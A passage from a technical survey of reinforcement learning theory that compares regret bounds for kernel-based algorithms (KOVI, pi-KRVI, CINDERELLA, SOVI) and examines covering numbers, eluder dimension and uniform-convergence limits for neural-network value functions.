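Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) extend LSVI-UCB to kernels in *On Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, KOVI, runs kernel ridge regression at each step of the backward sweep and adds the bonus above. They assume that the Bellman operator maps every function with values in $[0,H]$ into a ball of the RKHS. This holds, for example, if the rewards and the transition probabilities $P_h(s' \mid \cdot)$ lie in the unit ball for every next state $s'$.

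For $K$ episodes they use a cover of radius $\varepsilon = H/K$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the multiplier $\beta$ must satisfy

$$\frac{\beta^2}{H^2} \;\ge\; \Gamma(K) + \log N(H/K),$$

and the regret is then at most of order $\beta H\sqrt{K\,\Gamma(K)}$. If episodes have only one step, the regression targets are plain rewards and the cover is unnecessary. In that case $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{\Gamma(K)}$ and the regret of order $\Gamma(K)\sqrt{K}$, which Yang and colleagues note is the known rate for this kind of algorithm in kernel bandits.

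With longer episodes, $\beta$ appears on both sides of the condition, because the cover has to include bonuses as large as $\beta$ allows. In LSVI-UCB this was harmless, since the log covering number depended on $\beta$ only through a logarithm. Now it depends on a power. Writing $x = \beta/H$, the bonus term requires

$$x^2 \ge (xK)^{2d/\nu}.$$

If $d \ge \nu$, no $x \ge 1$ satisfies this for any $K > 1$, because raising $\beta$ enlarges the cover faster than it enlarges the allowance for error. If $d < \nu$, the smallest solution is $x = K^{d/(\nu-d)}$, which is below $\sqrt{K}$ only when $\nu > 3d$. The information gain imposes a further condition. Vakili and Olkhovskaya calculate that the published bound for Matérn kernels is sublinear only if $\nu > d(d+1)/2$, which means $\nu > 21$ for six coordinates.

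Maran, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Local Linearity*, credit KOVI with a better rate for Matérn kernels,

$$K^{\frac{\nu+3d/2}{2\nu+d}}.$$

This equals $\Gamma(K)\sqrt{K}$ with the sharper bound on the information gain, so it assumes the log covering number is at most $\Gamma(K)$. Even under that assumption, the exponent reaches 1 when $d = 2\nu$, and the bound is vacuous for all larger $d$. The exponent in the example is 1.05.

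Very smooth kernels avoid the problem in principle. For the squared exponential kernel, Yang and colleagues prove regret of order $H^2(\log K)^{1+3d/2}\sqrt{K}$, including a factor of $(\log K)^{d/2}$ from the cover. But for $d = 6$ the logarithm has exponent 10, and the bound is vacuous for the first $10^{39}$ episodes, even ignoring the constants and the horizon.

Another way to avoid the problem is to assume that all the optimistic value functions lie in an RKHS with bounded norm. *Kernel-Based Function Approximation for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Vakili and Olkhovskaya, 2024) uses an assumption of this kind for problems without episodes and obtains regret of order $T^{(3p+5)/(4p+4)}$ after $T$ steps, which is $T^{0.93}$ in the example. The assumption concerns functions that the algorithm produces, and it is hard to justify because taking a maximum over actions can create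 kinks that smooth kernel spaces exclude.

### A cover of the wrong states

In 2023, Vakili and Olkhovskaya announced a much better rate for episodic problems, the first to match the lower bound for kernel bandits. Their algorithm, $\pi$-KRVI, divides the state-action cube into cubic cells and runs a separate kernel regression in each. When a cell with side $\rho$ contains about $\rho^{-2\nu}$ observations, the algorithm halves every side, which gives $2^d$ new cells.

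Small cells simplify the regression because functions in the RKHS vary little within them. On a cell with side $\rho$, the eigenvalues shrink by a factor of $\rho^{2\nu}$. The splitting rule keeps the number of observations in each cell low enough for this shrinkage to offset it, so the information gain in each cell is only of order $\log K$. The log covering number of the functions restricted to that cell is also of order $\log K$. The paper therefore concludes that $\beta$ can be of order $H\sqrt{\log(KH/\delta)}$, with no power of $K$.

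The rest is a count of cells. If visits are spread evenly, there are about $M = K^{d/(2\nu+d)}$ cells, each with $K/M$ visits. The errors in one cell add up to about $\sqrt{K/M}$, and those in all cells to

$$\sqrt{MK} = K^{\frac{\nu+d}{2\nu+d}}.$$

This is $K^{0.77}$ in the example, and it is sublinear for every $\nu > 0$.

Maran and colleagues found the mistake in the covering step. The regression in a cell uses transitions that start in the cell, and its targets are $r + V_{h+1}(s')$, where the next state $s'$ can be anywhere. A cover of the functions restricted to the starting cell gives no guarantee about $V_{h+1}(s')$ when $s'$ lies outside that cell. They write that they "find no justification for this choice" of cover.

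They also point to the tabular case, where each cell is a single state-action pair. If covering the value function on one state were enough, the optimal regret would follow immediately, and the work of Azar and colleagues would have been unnecessary. This shortcut gives a false bound in the example with 100 equally likely next states. On one state, a value function is a number between 0 and 1, so 50 grid points cover it to within 0.01. With ten samples and 95% confidence, the covering lemma would then bound the error by 0.64, but the table that value iteration produces has an error of at least 0.90 on every draw. A correct cover of all 100 entries has a log covering number of about 390 and gives a bound of about 4.5, which is vacuous because the error cannot exceed 1.

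A correct cover for $\pi$-KRVI must account for the value function on every cell of the partition. This multiplies the log covering number by roughly $M$ and $\beta$ by $\sqrt{M}$. The regret bound becomes $M\sqrt{K}$, whose exponent in $K$ is $(\nu+3d/2)/(2\nu+d)$, so the partition alone does not improve on the rate credited to KOVI.

The gap is in the proof, and nobody has shown that the algorithm performs worse than claimed. *Minimax Regret for Sobolev Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reports that a 2026 paper by Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, which shares an author with the original work, discusses the same issue. In 2024, Vakili posed the underlying question as an open problem, asking whether the kernel assumption on transitions permits sublinear regret at all and how slowly regret can grow with the number of episodes and the horizon.

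### Local linearity

Maran and colleagues answered the first part for Matérn kernels by accepting the full cover and choosing coarser cells. Their algorithm, CINDERELLA, relies on what they call local linearity: the problem is approximately linear in each cell, with different weights in different cells. This holds because the Bellman operator averages over next states whose distribution varies smoothly with the state and action, so it turns any bounded function into a smooth one. In a small cell, a Taylor polynomial approximates a smooth function well, and a polynomial is linear in its coefficients.

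For cells of side $\rho$, there are about $M = \rho^{-d}$ cells and the approximation error is of order $\rho^\nu$. In the example, each polynomial has 28 coefficients. A learner could treat the whole problem as a single linear one with $28M$ features, but the known guarantee for such problems multiplies the approximation error by the square root of the number of features. Ignoring the horizon and constants, the regret would be of order

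$$M\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{M}\,\rho^\nu K,$$

and the best choice of $\rho$ again gives the exponent $(\nu+3d/2)/(2\nu+d)$. CINDERELLA keeps the regressions in different cells separate, and the analysis then removes the factor $\sqrt{M}$ from the second term. Balancing $\rho^{-d}\sqrt{K}$ against $\rho^\nu K$ gives

$$K^{\frac{\nu+2d}{2\nu+2d}}.$$

The exponent is below 1 for every $\nu$ and $d$ (0.85 in the example), which was not true of any earlier valid bound for these kernels. Covering the value functions on $M$ cells still increases the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$, which is included in the term $M\sqrt{K}$.

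Like GOLF, CINDERELLA is optimistic only at the initial state and must optimise over all steps jointly, and the paper gives no efficient method for doing so. With $H = 10$, the factor of 28 and the horizon alone make the bound vacuous for the first $4 \times 10^{16}$ episodes.

Maran and colleagues saw two possibilities for the optimal rate. The cover may be unavoidable, in which case their exponent is the best possible, or a finer analysis may remove the cover, as in the tabular case, and lower the exponent to the bandit value $(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)$.

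### The minimax rate for Sobolev kernels

Both guesses were wrong. In October 2026, Hu and Simchi-Levi proved that for kernels whose RKHS is a Sobolev space, which include all Matérn kernels, the optimal regret is of order $K^{\max(e_A, e_B)}$ up to logarithmic factors, where

$$e_A = \frac{\nu+d_A}{2\nu+d_A}, \qquad e_B = \frac{\nu+\tfrac{3}{2}d_S+d_A}{2\nu+2d_S+d_A}.$$

The table compares the exponents for $\nu = 2.5$, $d_S = 4$ and $d_A = 2$. The last column shows the factor by which the number of episodes must grow to halve each bound on the average loss.

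| Algorithm | Exponent of $K$ | Value | Episodes to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| KOVI | $(\nu+3d/2)/(2\nu+d)$ | 1.05 | never |
| CINDERELLA | $(\nu+2d)/(2\nu+2d)$ | 0.85 | 111 times |
| $\pi$-KRVI (proof has a gap) | $(\nu+d)/(2\nu+d)$ | 0.77 | 21 times |
| SOVI, the algorithm of Hu and Simchi-Levi | $\max(e_A,e_B)$ | 0.70 | 10 times |

The rate that Vakili and Olkhovskaya announced is therefore achievable for Matérn kernels with a different algorithm, but the rate is not optimal. The bandit lower bound does not apply to reinforcement learning because the learner chooses only the action, not every coordinate of its input as a bandit learner does. The kernel assumption limits the density of the next state, so from the second step on, no policy can visit a small region of states often, and large errors there have little effect.

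#### Why no algorithm can do better

The proof of the lower bound places small bumps at unknown locations in the transition probabilities. Each bump has height $\eta$ and width $w$, and makes one small range of actions better by $\eta$. A bump has RKHS norm of order $\eta w^{-\nu}$, and $n$ bumps in separate places have norm of order $\eta\sqrt{n}\,w^{-\nu}$. Since the total norm is limited, adding more bumps of the same width means making each one lower. The agent needs about $w^{-d_A}/\eta^2$ visits to the states a bump covers to find which of the $w^{-d_A}$ possible ranges of actions it improves.

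If every episode starts in the same state, the problem is a bandit over the actions alone, and one bump with $\eta = w^\nu$ is enough. Setting the required number of visits equal to $K$ gives $w = K^{-1/(2\nu+d_A)}$ and regret $K\eta = K^{e_A}$.

If the states are spread evenly, each of $w^{-d_S}$ regions of the state space can have a different bump. The bumps share the norm, which reduces their height to $\eta = w^{\nu+d_S/2}$, but each region receives only $Kw^{d_S}$ visits. The same calculation then gives regret $K^{e_B}$.

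Both exponents equal 3/4 when $d_A = 2\nu$. With more action coordinates, $e_A$ is larger and does not depend on the number of state coordinates. With fewer, as in the example, $e_B$ is larger but stays below 3/4 however many state coordinates there are. CINDERELLA's exponent, by contrast, approaches 1 as state coordinates are added.

#### How SOVI handles targets that depend on the data

SOVI (Sobolev Optimal Value Iteration) begins with a fixed ball in the RKHS as its set of candidate value functions. Before each episode, it discards the candidates that conflict with the data and chooses optimistically among the rest. Its regression targets contain no bonus, so the class to cover consists only of the maxima $\max_a f(s,a)$ of functions in the ball. The cover is in the supremum norm over the whole state space, so it is valid wherever the next state falls.

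A single cover would still enlarge the regret bound, so Hu and Simchi-Levi use Dudley's entropy integral instead. Truncating the eigenexpansion overstates the size of a Sobolev ball, because it keeps the same eigenfunctions for every member. The true log covering number is of order $(1/\varepsilon)^{2d/(2\nu+d)}$. The integral converges when this exponent is below 2, which holds for every positive $\nu$. In the example the exponent is 1.09 rather than 2.4. The resulting bound depends on the dimension, the horizon and the norms but not on the number of episodes $K$, so reusing the data adds no power of $K$ to the regret.

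The other difficulty is approximation. Like CINDERELLA, SOVI fits a polynomial in each cell. It then applies two tests to each candidate, the first of which checks the Bellman residuals in every cell against the polynomials. A candidate can pass this test and still have errors of order $\rho^\nu$ that the polynomials cannot represent. If the analysis had to allow for errors of this size at every data point, balancing them against the estimation error would give the exponent 0.77 in the example.

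But all of a candidate's remaining errors come from one function with bounded norm, so they cannot be large in every cell at once. The second test therefore draws random Gaussian weights whose correlations follow the kernel, and rejects candidates whose residuals align too closely with them. The approximation error averaged over states is then of order $\rho^{\nu+d_S/2}$, as if the function had $d_S/2$ more derivatives.

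Averaging does not help at the first step, where an adversary may choose the same state repeatedly. There SOVI uses coarse cells for states it has rarely seen and finer ones for states that recur. It also builds an explicit $\varepsilon$-cover of the possible approximation errors, treats each member as an expert that recommends an action, and shifts weight towards the experts whose recommendations turn out well. SOVI therefore has to compute with the cover, which appeared only in the proof for most of the earlier algorithms.

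### What remains of the open problem

The result settles how regret grows with the number of episodes for Sobolev kernels. Vakili's question was about kernels in general, but Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open which properties of a kernel determine the rate outside this family. The best dependence on the horizon is also unknown. Their upper bound is polynomial in the horizon, the dimension and the norms, but it contains $(2+d)^{\lfloor\nu\rfloor+7\nu+6}$, which is about $10^{23}$ in the example. With $H = 10$, the bound is still vacuous after $10^{86}$ episodes, even without its unspecified constant and logarithmic factor.

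No efficient algorithm is known to reach the optimal rate, because constructing SOVI's partitions and covers can take a lot of computation. KOVI, by contrast, runs in polynomial time. Vakili and Olkhovskaya ask whether the weak bounds for standard optimistic methods like KOVI are due to the methods themselves or only to the proofs. The minimax result does not resolve this question.

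## Neural networks: what covering numbers and the eluder dimension say about them

Unlike kernel classes, neural networks have a fixed number of weights, so their log covering numbers grow only logarithmically as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. But that logarithm is multiplied by the number of weights, which is often in the millions or billions.

### A cover from counting weights

Let $f_w$ be a network whose $W$ weights form a vector $w$ of length at most $R$. Suppose that moving $w$ by some distance changes the output by at most $L$ times that distance, whatever the input. A cover of the ball of weights with radius $\varepsilon/L$ then gives an $\varepsilon$-cover of the networks, and the volume argument for linear classes gives

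$$\log N(\varepsilon) \le W\log\Big(1+\frac{2RL}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

The constant $L$ depends on the depth. A ReLU network alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix and replacing every negative entry of the result with zero. Replacing negative entries with zero never increases the distance between two vectors, and multiplying by a matrix increases it by at most a factor equal to the matrix's spectral norm. Suppose the network has $D$ layers with spectral norms of at most $s$, where $s \ge 1$, and inputs of length at most 1. Changing one matrix by $\Delta$ then changes the output by at most $s^{D-1}\|\Delta\|$, and adding up the layers gives $L = \sqrt{D}\,s^{D-1}$. If $s > 1$, $L$ grows exponentially with depth, but it adds only about $D\log s$ per weight to the logarithm of the covering number.

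For example, suppose a network has a million weights, $R = 100$, and five layers with spectral norms of at most 3. At $\varepsilon = 1$, which is 1% of the largest possible value when $\gamma = 0.99$, the logarithm is about 10.5, so $\log N(\varepsilon)$ is about $10^7$.

### What the bound requires of a deep agent

With $\log N = 10^7$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, the number of tuples that Chen and Jiang's theorem requires for fitted Q-iteration is

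$$n \approx \frac{C\log N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4} = \frac{10 \cdot 10^7}{0.1^2 \cdot 0.01^4} = 10^{18}.$$

A simulator producing a million transitions per second would need more than 30,000 years to generate them. The constants in the theorem raise the number of transitions to about $1.5 \times 10^{20}$, and a much finer cover, with $\varepsilon = 1/n$, would multiply that by about five.

The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari games from screen images in 2015, has about 1.7 million weights. Its replay memory holds a million transitions (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2019, *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*), and the agent collected about 50 million per game during training. For 50 million transitions, the formula bounds the policy's loss by about 14,000 times $V_{\max}$, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than $V_{\max}$. The theorem does not strictly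 apply to DQN, which gathers its own data, but learning is no easier for an agent that has to explore.

Network size is only part of the reason. Even for a class of two functions, the same formula requires about 690 million tuples before the bound falls below $V_{\max}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon contributes a factor of $10^8$, which is more than the million weights contribute. Better measures of network size could therefore remove at most about seven of the 18 orders of magnitude.

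### Dimensions and norms

Bounds on the VC dimension can hold however large the weights are. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved in 2019 that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with $W$ weights and $D$ layers is at most of order $WD\log W$, and that some networks nearly reach this bound. The pseudo-dimension has an upper bound of the same order. In the example, this bound is about $7 \times 10^7$ before constants, so it does not improve on counting weights.

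Norm-based covers depend on how large the weights are. In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky measure distance as the root-mean-square difference on the sample. For inputs of length at most 1, their log covering number is of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^D s_i^2\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^D (b_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^3,$$

times the logarithm of the network's width. Here $s_i$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$, and $b_i$ measures how far its weights are from a reference matrix fixed in advance, such as their initial values. The number of weights appears only inside the logarithm, so a very wide network can have a small cover if training moves its weights only slightly.

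The product of spectral norms often cancels this advantage. With five layers, $s_i = 3$ and $b_i = 10s_i$, the product of the squared norms is 59,049 and the cubed sum is 12,500. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the bound on the log covering number is about $7 \times 10^8$ before the logarithmic factor, 70 times the bound from counting weights. It also grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ when $\varepsilon$ shrinks, while the bound from counting weights grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

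### Very wide networks as kernel models

The number of weights also drops out if the network is so wide that training barely changes any one of them. Its output is then almost linear in the change of the weights:

$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \big\langle \nabla_w f(x;w_0),\, w-w_0\big\rangle,$$

where $w_0$ contains the random initial weights. The gradient acts as a fixed feature vector, and the inner product of the gradients at two inputs is a kernel. As the width grows, this kernel approaches a limit that no longer depends on the initial weights, the neural tangent kernel.

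Yang and colleagues use this approximation in NOVI, the neural version of their kernel algorithm KOVI. NOVI fits a two-layer network at each step of the backward sweep and computes the exploration bonus from its gradients. Its regret bound is KOVI's bound with the network's kernel, plus an approximation error. This error falls with the number of neurons $m$ as $m^{-1/12}$, up to logarithms, so halving it takes about 4,096 times as many neurons.

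The theorem also requires $m$ to be at least of order $\beta^{12}K^{13}H^{14}$, where $\beta$ again multiplies the bonus. For 1,000 episodes of ten steps, $K^{13}H^{14}$ alone is $10^{53}$. The regret bound, like KOVI's, grows too fast whenever the kernel's eigenvalues decay slowly.

Such a model also poorly describes networks that learn their own features. *Going Beyond Linear RL* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier results that even ordinary networks can have a norm exponential in the input dimension when written as members of a kernel space. With $d$ input features, methods based on the tangent kernel need $d^{\,\text{poly}(1/\varepsilon)}$ samples to approximate a two-layer network to accuracy $\varepsilon$.

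### Accuracy on the data and accuracy everywhere

VC and norm-based covers only require functions to be close on the sample. This can be enough for fitted Q-iteration with independent tuples, because the regressions evaluate functions only at observed states and concentrability extends the bound on average error to other policies. It is not enough for an optimistic agent, whose estimate must be an upper bound at states it has not yet visited, because two networks that agree on all the data can differ there by any amount the class allows.

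Long and Han (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, show how much harder this is. They consider any method that receives the exact values of a function at $n$ points and returns an estimate of the whole function. Suppose some $f$ in the class is zero at all $n$ points, and $-f$ is in the class too. The method returns the same estimate for both, so for one of them its largest error is at least the largest value of $|f|$. For the unit ball of a kernel space with eigenvalues $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, this argument gives

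$$\text{worst-case supremum error} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{n+1}+\sigma_{n+2}+\cdots}.$$

In the worst case, an estimate that must never fall below the true function exceeds it on average by at least the sum under the root.

For the tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, Long and Han report that this sum falls only as $n^{-\alpha/d}$ for some constant $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ were 2 and $d$ were 100, halving the bound on the supremum error would take $2^{100}$ times as many points. The average error under the data distribution falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, even with noisy observations, so 16 times as much data halves the bound on the average error in any dimension.

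They also measure how much this difference matters in a given problem, using a quantity $\Delta(\epsilon)$. It concerns the functions in the unit ball whose root-mean-square size under a sampling distribution $\nu$ is at most $\epsilon$. $\Delta(\epsilon)$ is the largest average that any of these functions can reach under the state-action distribution of any policy, when $\nu$ is chosen to make that maximum as small as possible. If only the reward function is unknown, any algorithm that makes $n$ noisy simulator calls has a worst-case error of at least $\Delta(n^{-1/2})/12$ in estimating the optimal value. For kernel spaces and wide two-layer networks, a simple regression method loses at most about $H\Delta(n^{-1/4})$. With concentrability $C$, $\Delta(\epsilon)$ is at most $\sqrt{C}\epsilon$, whatever the dimension. If policies can concentrate on any small region of a high-dimensional space,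 $\Delta(\epsilon)$ can shrink extremely slowly as $\epsilon$ decreases.

### Theorems for deep fitted Q-iteration

Fan and colleagues analyse a simplified DQN that replaces the replay memory with a fresh batch of $n$ independent tuples in every round, and they assume that training finds the best-fitting network. DQN's target network, a copy of the weights that stays fixed for many updates, then corresponds to the previous function $f_{k-1}$ in fitted Q-iteration.

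Their networks are sparse, with at most $s$ nonzero weights per action, and no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value. They assume that the Bellman operator turns every such network into a smooth function of the state, or into a composition of smooth functions. This holds, for example, if the rewards and transition densities are smooth.

The cover determines how large the network should be. For a function of $r$ variables with smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, $\beta$ bounded derivatives), a network with $s$ nonzero weights has an approximation error of about $s^{-\beta/r}$. The log covering number is about $s$ times the number of actions. Ignoring logarithms and the number of actions, the squared error in one round is therefore of order

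$$s^{-2\beta/r} + \frac{s}{n}.$$

The best choice is $s = n^{r/(2\beta+r)}$, which gives an error of $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+r)}$ before squaring. This is the optimal rate for ordinary regression on such functions. The cover is still needed with fresh data because the learner picks each regression function after seeing the batch.

For $\beta = 2$ and $r = 10$, the error falls as $n^{-1/7}$, so halving it takes 128 times as much data. With a million tuples, the theorem's network would have about 19,000 nonzero weights, before constants and logarithms, while DQN's network is dense and has 1.7 million. If the state is an image of 84 by 84 pixels, $r$ is 7,056 and halving the error takes about $10^{1063}$ times as much data. The rate can be much faster if the target is a composition of simpler functions. For a sum of smooth functions of one pixel each, it is $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, so halving the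 error takes about six times as much data when $\beta = 2$. The theorem thus explains how deep networks could succeed on images, provided that the Bellman operator produces functions with such a structure, which the theorem does not establish for Atari games.

Nguyen-Tang (2021), in *On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks*, allows for the dependence that fresh batches remove. The smoothness condition is also weaker, since it uses Besov spaces, which include functions that are smooth in some places and rough in others. For state-action pairs with $d$ coordinates and smoothness $\alpha$, the required number of samples is of order

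$$\frac{\kappa^{1+d/\alpha}}{(1-\gamma)^{4+4d/\alpha}\;\varepsilon^{2+2d/\alpha}},$$

where $\kappa$ measures the mismatch between the data and the policies, as concentrability does. When $\alpha$ is much larger than $d$, the exponents approach those of Chen and Jiang. For $d = 10$, $\alpha = 2$, $\kappa = 10$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives $10^{66}$.

In terms of $\varepsilon$ alone, Nguyen-Tang's theorem requires $\varepsilon^{-12}$ samples in this example, while the rate of Fan and colleagues corresponds to $\varepsilon^{-7}$ per round. Reusing the data may not explain the whole gap, because the theorems also differ in their assumptions. *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a thesis that includes Nguyen-Tang's analysis, argues that earlier work either ignored the statistical dependence created by reusing data or handled it incorrectly.

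Huang and colleagues avoid smoothness assumptions by recovering the network's weights. They study two-layer ReLU networks with no more neurons $k$ than input features $d$, output weights of $\pm 1$, and a weight matrix that is not close to losing rank. They also assume a simulator that can start from a state and action with almost any chosen feature vector. The algorithm queries random Gaussian features, roughly estimates the weights from the moments of the responses, and then refines the estimate by gradient descent. Accurate weights make the network accurate at every input, including those the algorithm never queried.

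With completeness, this takes a number of samples polynomial in $d$ and $k$, times $1/\varepsilon^2$. With only realizability, the number is polynomial if the best action in every state beats the others by a large enough margin, and exponential in $k$ if transitions are deterministic. For networks with polynomial activations and deterministic transitions, the method does not need a simulator. A polynomial of degree $p$ built from $k$ neurons takes on the order of $dk$ samples, compared with $d^p$ for a linear method that uses every monomial as a feature. For $d = 100$, $k = 5$ and $p = 4$, $dk$ is 500 and $d^p$ is 100 million. However, networks in practice usually have far more neurons than these theorems allow, and different weights can produce the same function.

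### One neuron with an exponential eluder dimension

A single ReLU neuron $f(x) = \max(\langle\theta,x\rangle + b,\, 0)$ has only $d+1$ parameters. With $d = 20$, inputs of length at most 1, and parameters of total length at most 2, the log covering number at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is at most about 133. Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) prove in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* that the eluder dimension of this class is at least $50^{10}$, or about $10^{17}$. For linear functions in the same dimension, it is at most about 700.

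The construction places a small bump at each of many points on the unit sphere. Choose unit vectors whose inner products with one another are at most $1-\varepsilon$, and for each vector $u$ let

$$f_u(x) = \max\big(\langle u,x\rangle - (1-\varepsilon),\, 0\big).$$

This function equals $\varepsilon$ at $u$ and 0 at every other chosen vector. An agent that has observed zeros at all the earlier vectors can't rule out a bump at the next one. The sphere has room for at least $(1/2\varepsilon)^{d/2}$ such vectors, which gives $50^{10}$ in the example. The problem is the same as finding one good action among $A$, but here $A$ can be about $10^{17}$ even though the neuron has only 21 parameters.

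This difficulty would remain even with a tighter measure than the eluder dimension. Dong, Yang and Ma (2021), in *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, consider a one-step problem whose reward is a single ReLU neuron. They prove that any algorithm needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(d-2)}$ trials in the worst case to find a near-optimal action, even if the rewards contain no noise. For $d = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\varepsilon^{-(d-2)}$ is $10^{18}$.

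Dong and colleagues show that optimism can make an easy problem hard. When the true reward is linear but the class contains two-layer networks, the standard optimistic algorithm takes exponentially many trials. It keeps trying actions where the reward could still have a bump, and each failure rules out only a tiny part of the class.

The flat part of the ReLU function is essential to the construction. If the slope of the activation always lies between $\mu > 0$ and $L$, the eluder dimension of one neuron is at most of order $d(L/\mu)^2\log(RL/\varepsilon)$, where $R$ now bounds the length of the neuron's parameters. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant $c$ instead of setting them to zero, therefore avoids the exponential growth. But the protection disappears with a second layer, because two leaky neurons $\ell(z)$ and $\ell(-z)$ combine into an exact ReLU:

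$$\frac{\ell(z) + c\,\ell(-z)}{1-c^2} = \max(z,0).$$

Bias terms also matter. The networks of Huang and colleagues have none, so each neuron is active on half of all Gaussian inputs and random queries reveal it. The bump, by contrast, requires a bias close to $-1$.

Some highly nonlinear function classes, unlike standard neural networks, have a small eluder dimension and so are easy to explore. For example, Li and colleagues show that parity functions on $d$ bits have an eluder dimension of at most $d$, while any representation of them as a monotone function of linear features needs at least $2^{d/2}-1$ features.

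### Local guarantees

Dong and colleagues respond by comparing the agent with a weaker benchmark, the worst approximate local maximum of the reward. At an approximate local maximum, the slope is nearly zero and the curvature is at most slightly positive. Their algorithm, ViOlin, alternates between fitting a model to the data and taking the action the model predicts is best. The training loss also penalises errors in the slope and curvature of the predicted reward, so each step improves the true reward unless the agent is already near a local maximum.

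In problems with several steps, a policy's parameters take the place of the action. For a finite class $\Theta$ of deterministic environment models, and under smoothness conditions, the local regret after $T$ rounds is of order

$$\frac{T^{3/4}\,(\log|\Theta|)^{1/4}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

with further factors polynomial in the horizon and the smoothness constants. The logarithm of class size is back, with no eluder dimension beside it. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the bound is vacuous for at least the first 100 million rounds, even if all other factors are 1. The result also depends on the absence of noise. With noisy rewards, Dong and colleagues construct a class whose log size is only logarithmic in $d$, but for which finding a local maximum takes on the order of $d$ trials.

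How useful a local guarantee is depends on the reward. In the bump problem, every action on the flat part counts as a local maximum, so an agent that never earns anything satisfies the guarantee. If the reward is concave, every local maximum is global. Two-layer networks with a convex, increasing activation and negative output weights give a concave reward, and for them ViOlin has ordinary regret of order $T^{7/8}$.

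### Nagarajan and Kolter's argument against uniform convergence

The bounds so far cover every network in a class, including many that training would never produce. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that a bound can fail to be useful even when it covers only the networks that a given training algorithm returns on typical datasets.

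Their simplest example is a linear classifier for labels $y = \pm 1$. Each input has a signal part $yv$, where $v$ is a fixed vector, and a noise part $z$ with $p$ independent Gaussian coordinates. Suppose there are $n$ training examples, with $n\|v\|^2 = 4$ and $\|z\|^2$ about 32. One gradient step from zero gives weights $nv$ on the signal and $\sum_i y_iz_i$ on the noise. On a new input, the signal adds 4 to the score in favour of the correct label, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation $32\sqrt{n/p}$. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $p = 10^6$ this is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies about one new input in 25,000.

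Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a new dataset. The learned weights contain each example's original noise, so the reversed noise contributes about $-32$ to the score, which totals about $-28$. The classifier gets every example in this dataset wrong, although its true error rate is almost zero.

The reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original, so any collection of datasets with total probability above 1/2 contains some dataset and its reversal. A uniform bound that holds with high probability has to apply to the classifier trained on one of these two datasets and evaluated on the other, so the bound cannot be much below 1.

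Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a trained network. A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned to separate points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Its error on new points fell as they added training data. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The resulting dataset was as likely as the original, but the network misclassified nearly all of it. In other experiments on images of handwritten digits, norm-based bounds such as that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky grew with the size of the training set while the test error fell.

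Two replies keep uniform convergence but apply it differently. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) applies it to a substitute for the learned function. In the linear example, deleting the noise weights leaves a classifier that makes no errors and does not depend on the noise. The learned classifier disagrees with this substitute on about one new input in 25,000, so it errs at most about that often. The proof has to show separately that the two classifiers rarely disagree, which here follows from the known distribution of the noise.

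*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) requires the bound to hold only for functions with zero error on the sample at hand. The reversed dataset is then not a counterexample, because the classifier does not fit it. The paper shows that, for a linear regression problem with many irrelevant features, such a bound explains why the fitted function predicts well, while a bound on all functions of similar norm does not.

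### Learned targets

The argument also applies to fitted Q-iteration. The first round is ordinary regression because its target function is fixed, so a uniform bound over all pairs of regressor and target cannot be tighter than a bound for that round alone.

When regression targets are learned, a function with low test error can still produce bad targets. In the linear example, the score for the correct label is about 36 on the training inputs and 4 on new ones. A classifier uses only the sign of the score, so the difference is harmless. In reinforcement learning, the targets for the next regression depend on the function's values at next states, which often appear elsewhere in the data as starting states. These targets would be about nine times too large, even though the function is accurate on new inputs.

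Both replies therefore need changes before they can help. A substitute for the learned value function would have to stay close to it at the observed next states as well as at new ones. The auxiliary processes of Agarwal and colleagues provide such a substitute in the tabular case, where changing the samples at one state has a limited effect on the others. Considering only functions with zero training error is riskier, because a network that fits its targets exactly also fits the noise from each observed next state and passes it on to the next round.

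Experiments suggest that learned targets also change how much of its capacity a network uses. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effective rank of the features in a value network's last hidden layer, defined as the number of singular values needed to reach 99% of their sum. The rank fell as agents trained on their own value estimates, and performance often fell with it. The rank did not collapse in the same way when the targets were observed returns.

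A low effective rank does not justify a smaller cover, because the network learns its features from the same data as its output weights. The cover has to include every set of features that training could have produced, so the log covering number for DQN is still about $10^7$. If the 512 features in its last hidden layer were fixed in advance, the output weights for one action would have a log covering number of a few thousand.

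## Bounds on trained policies: fixed random seeds, PAC-Bayes and compression

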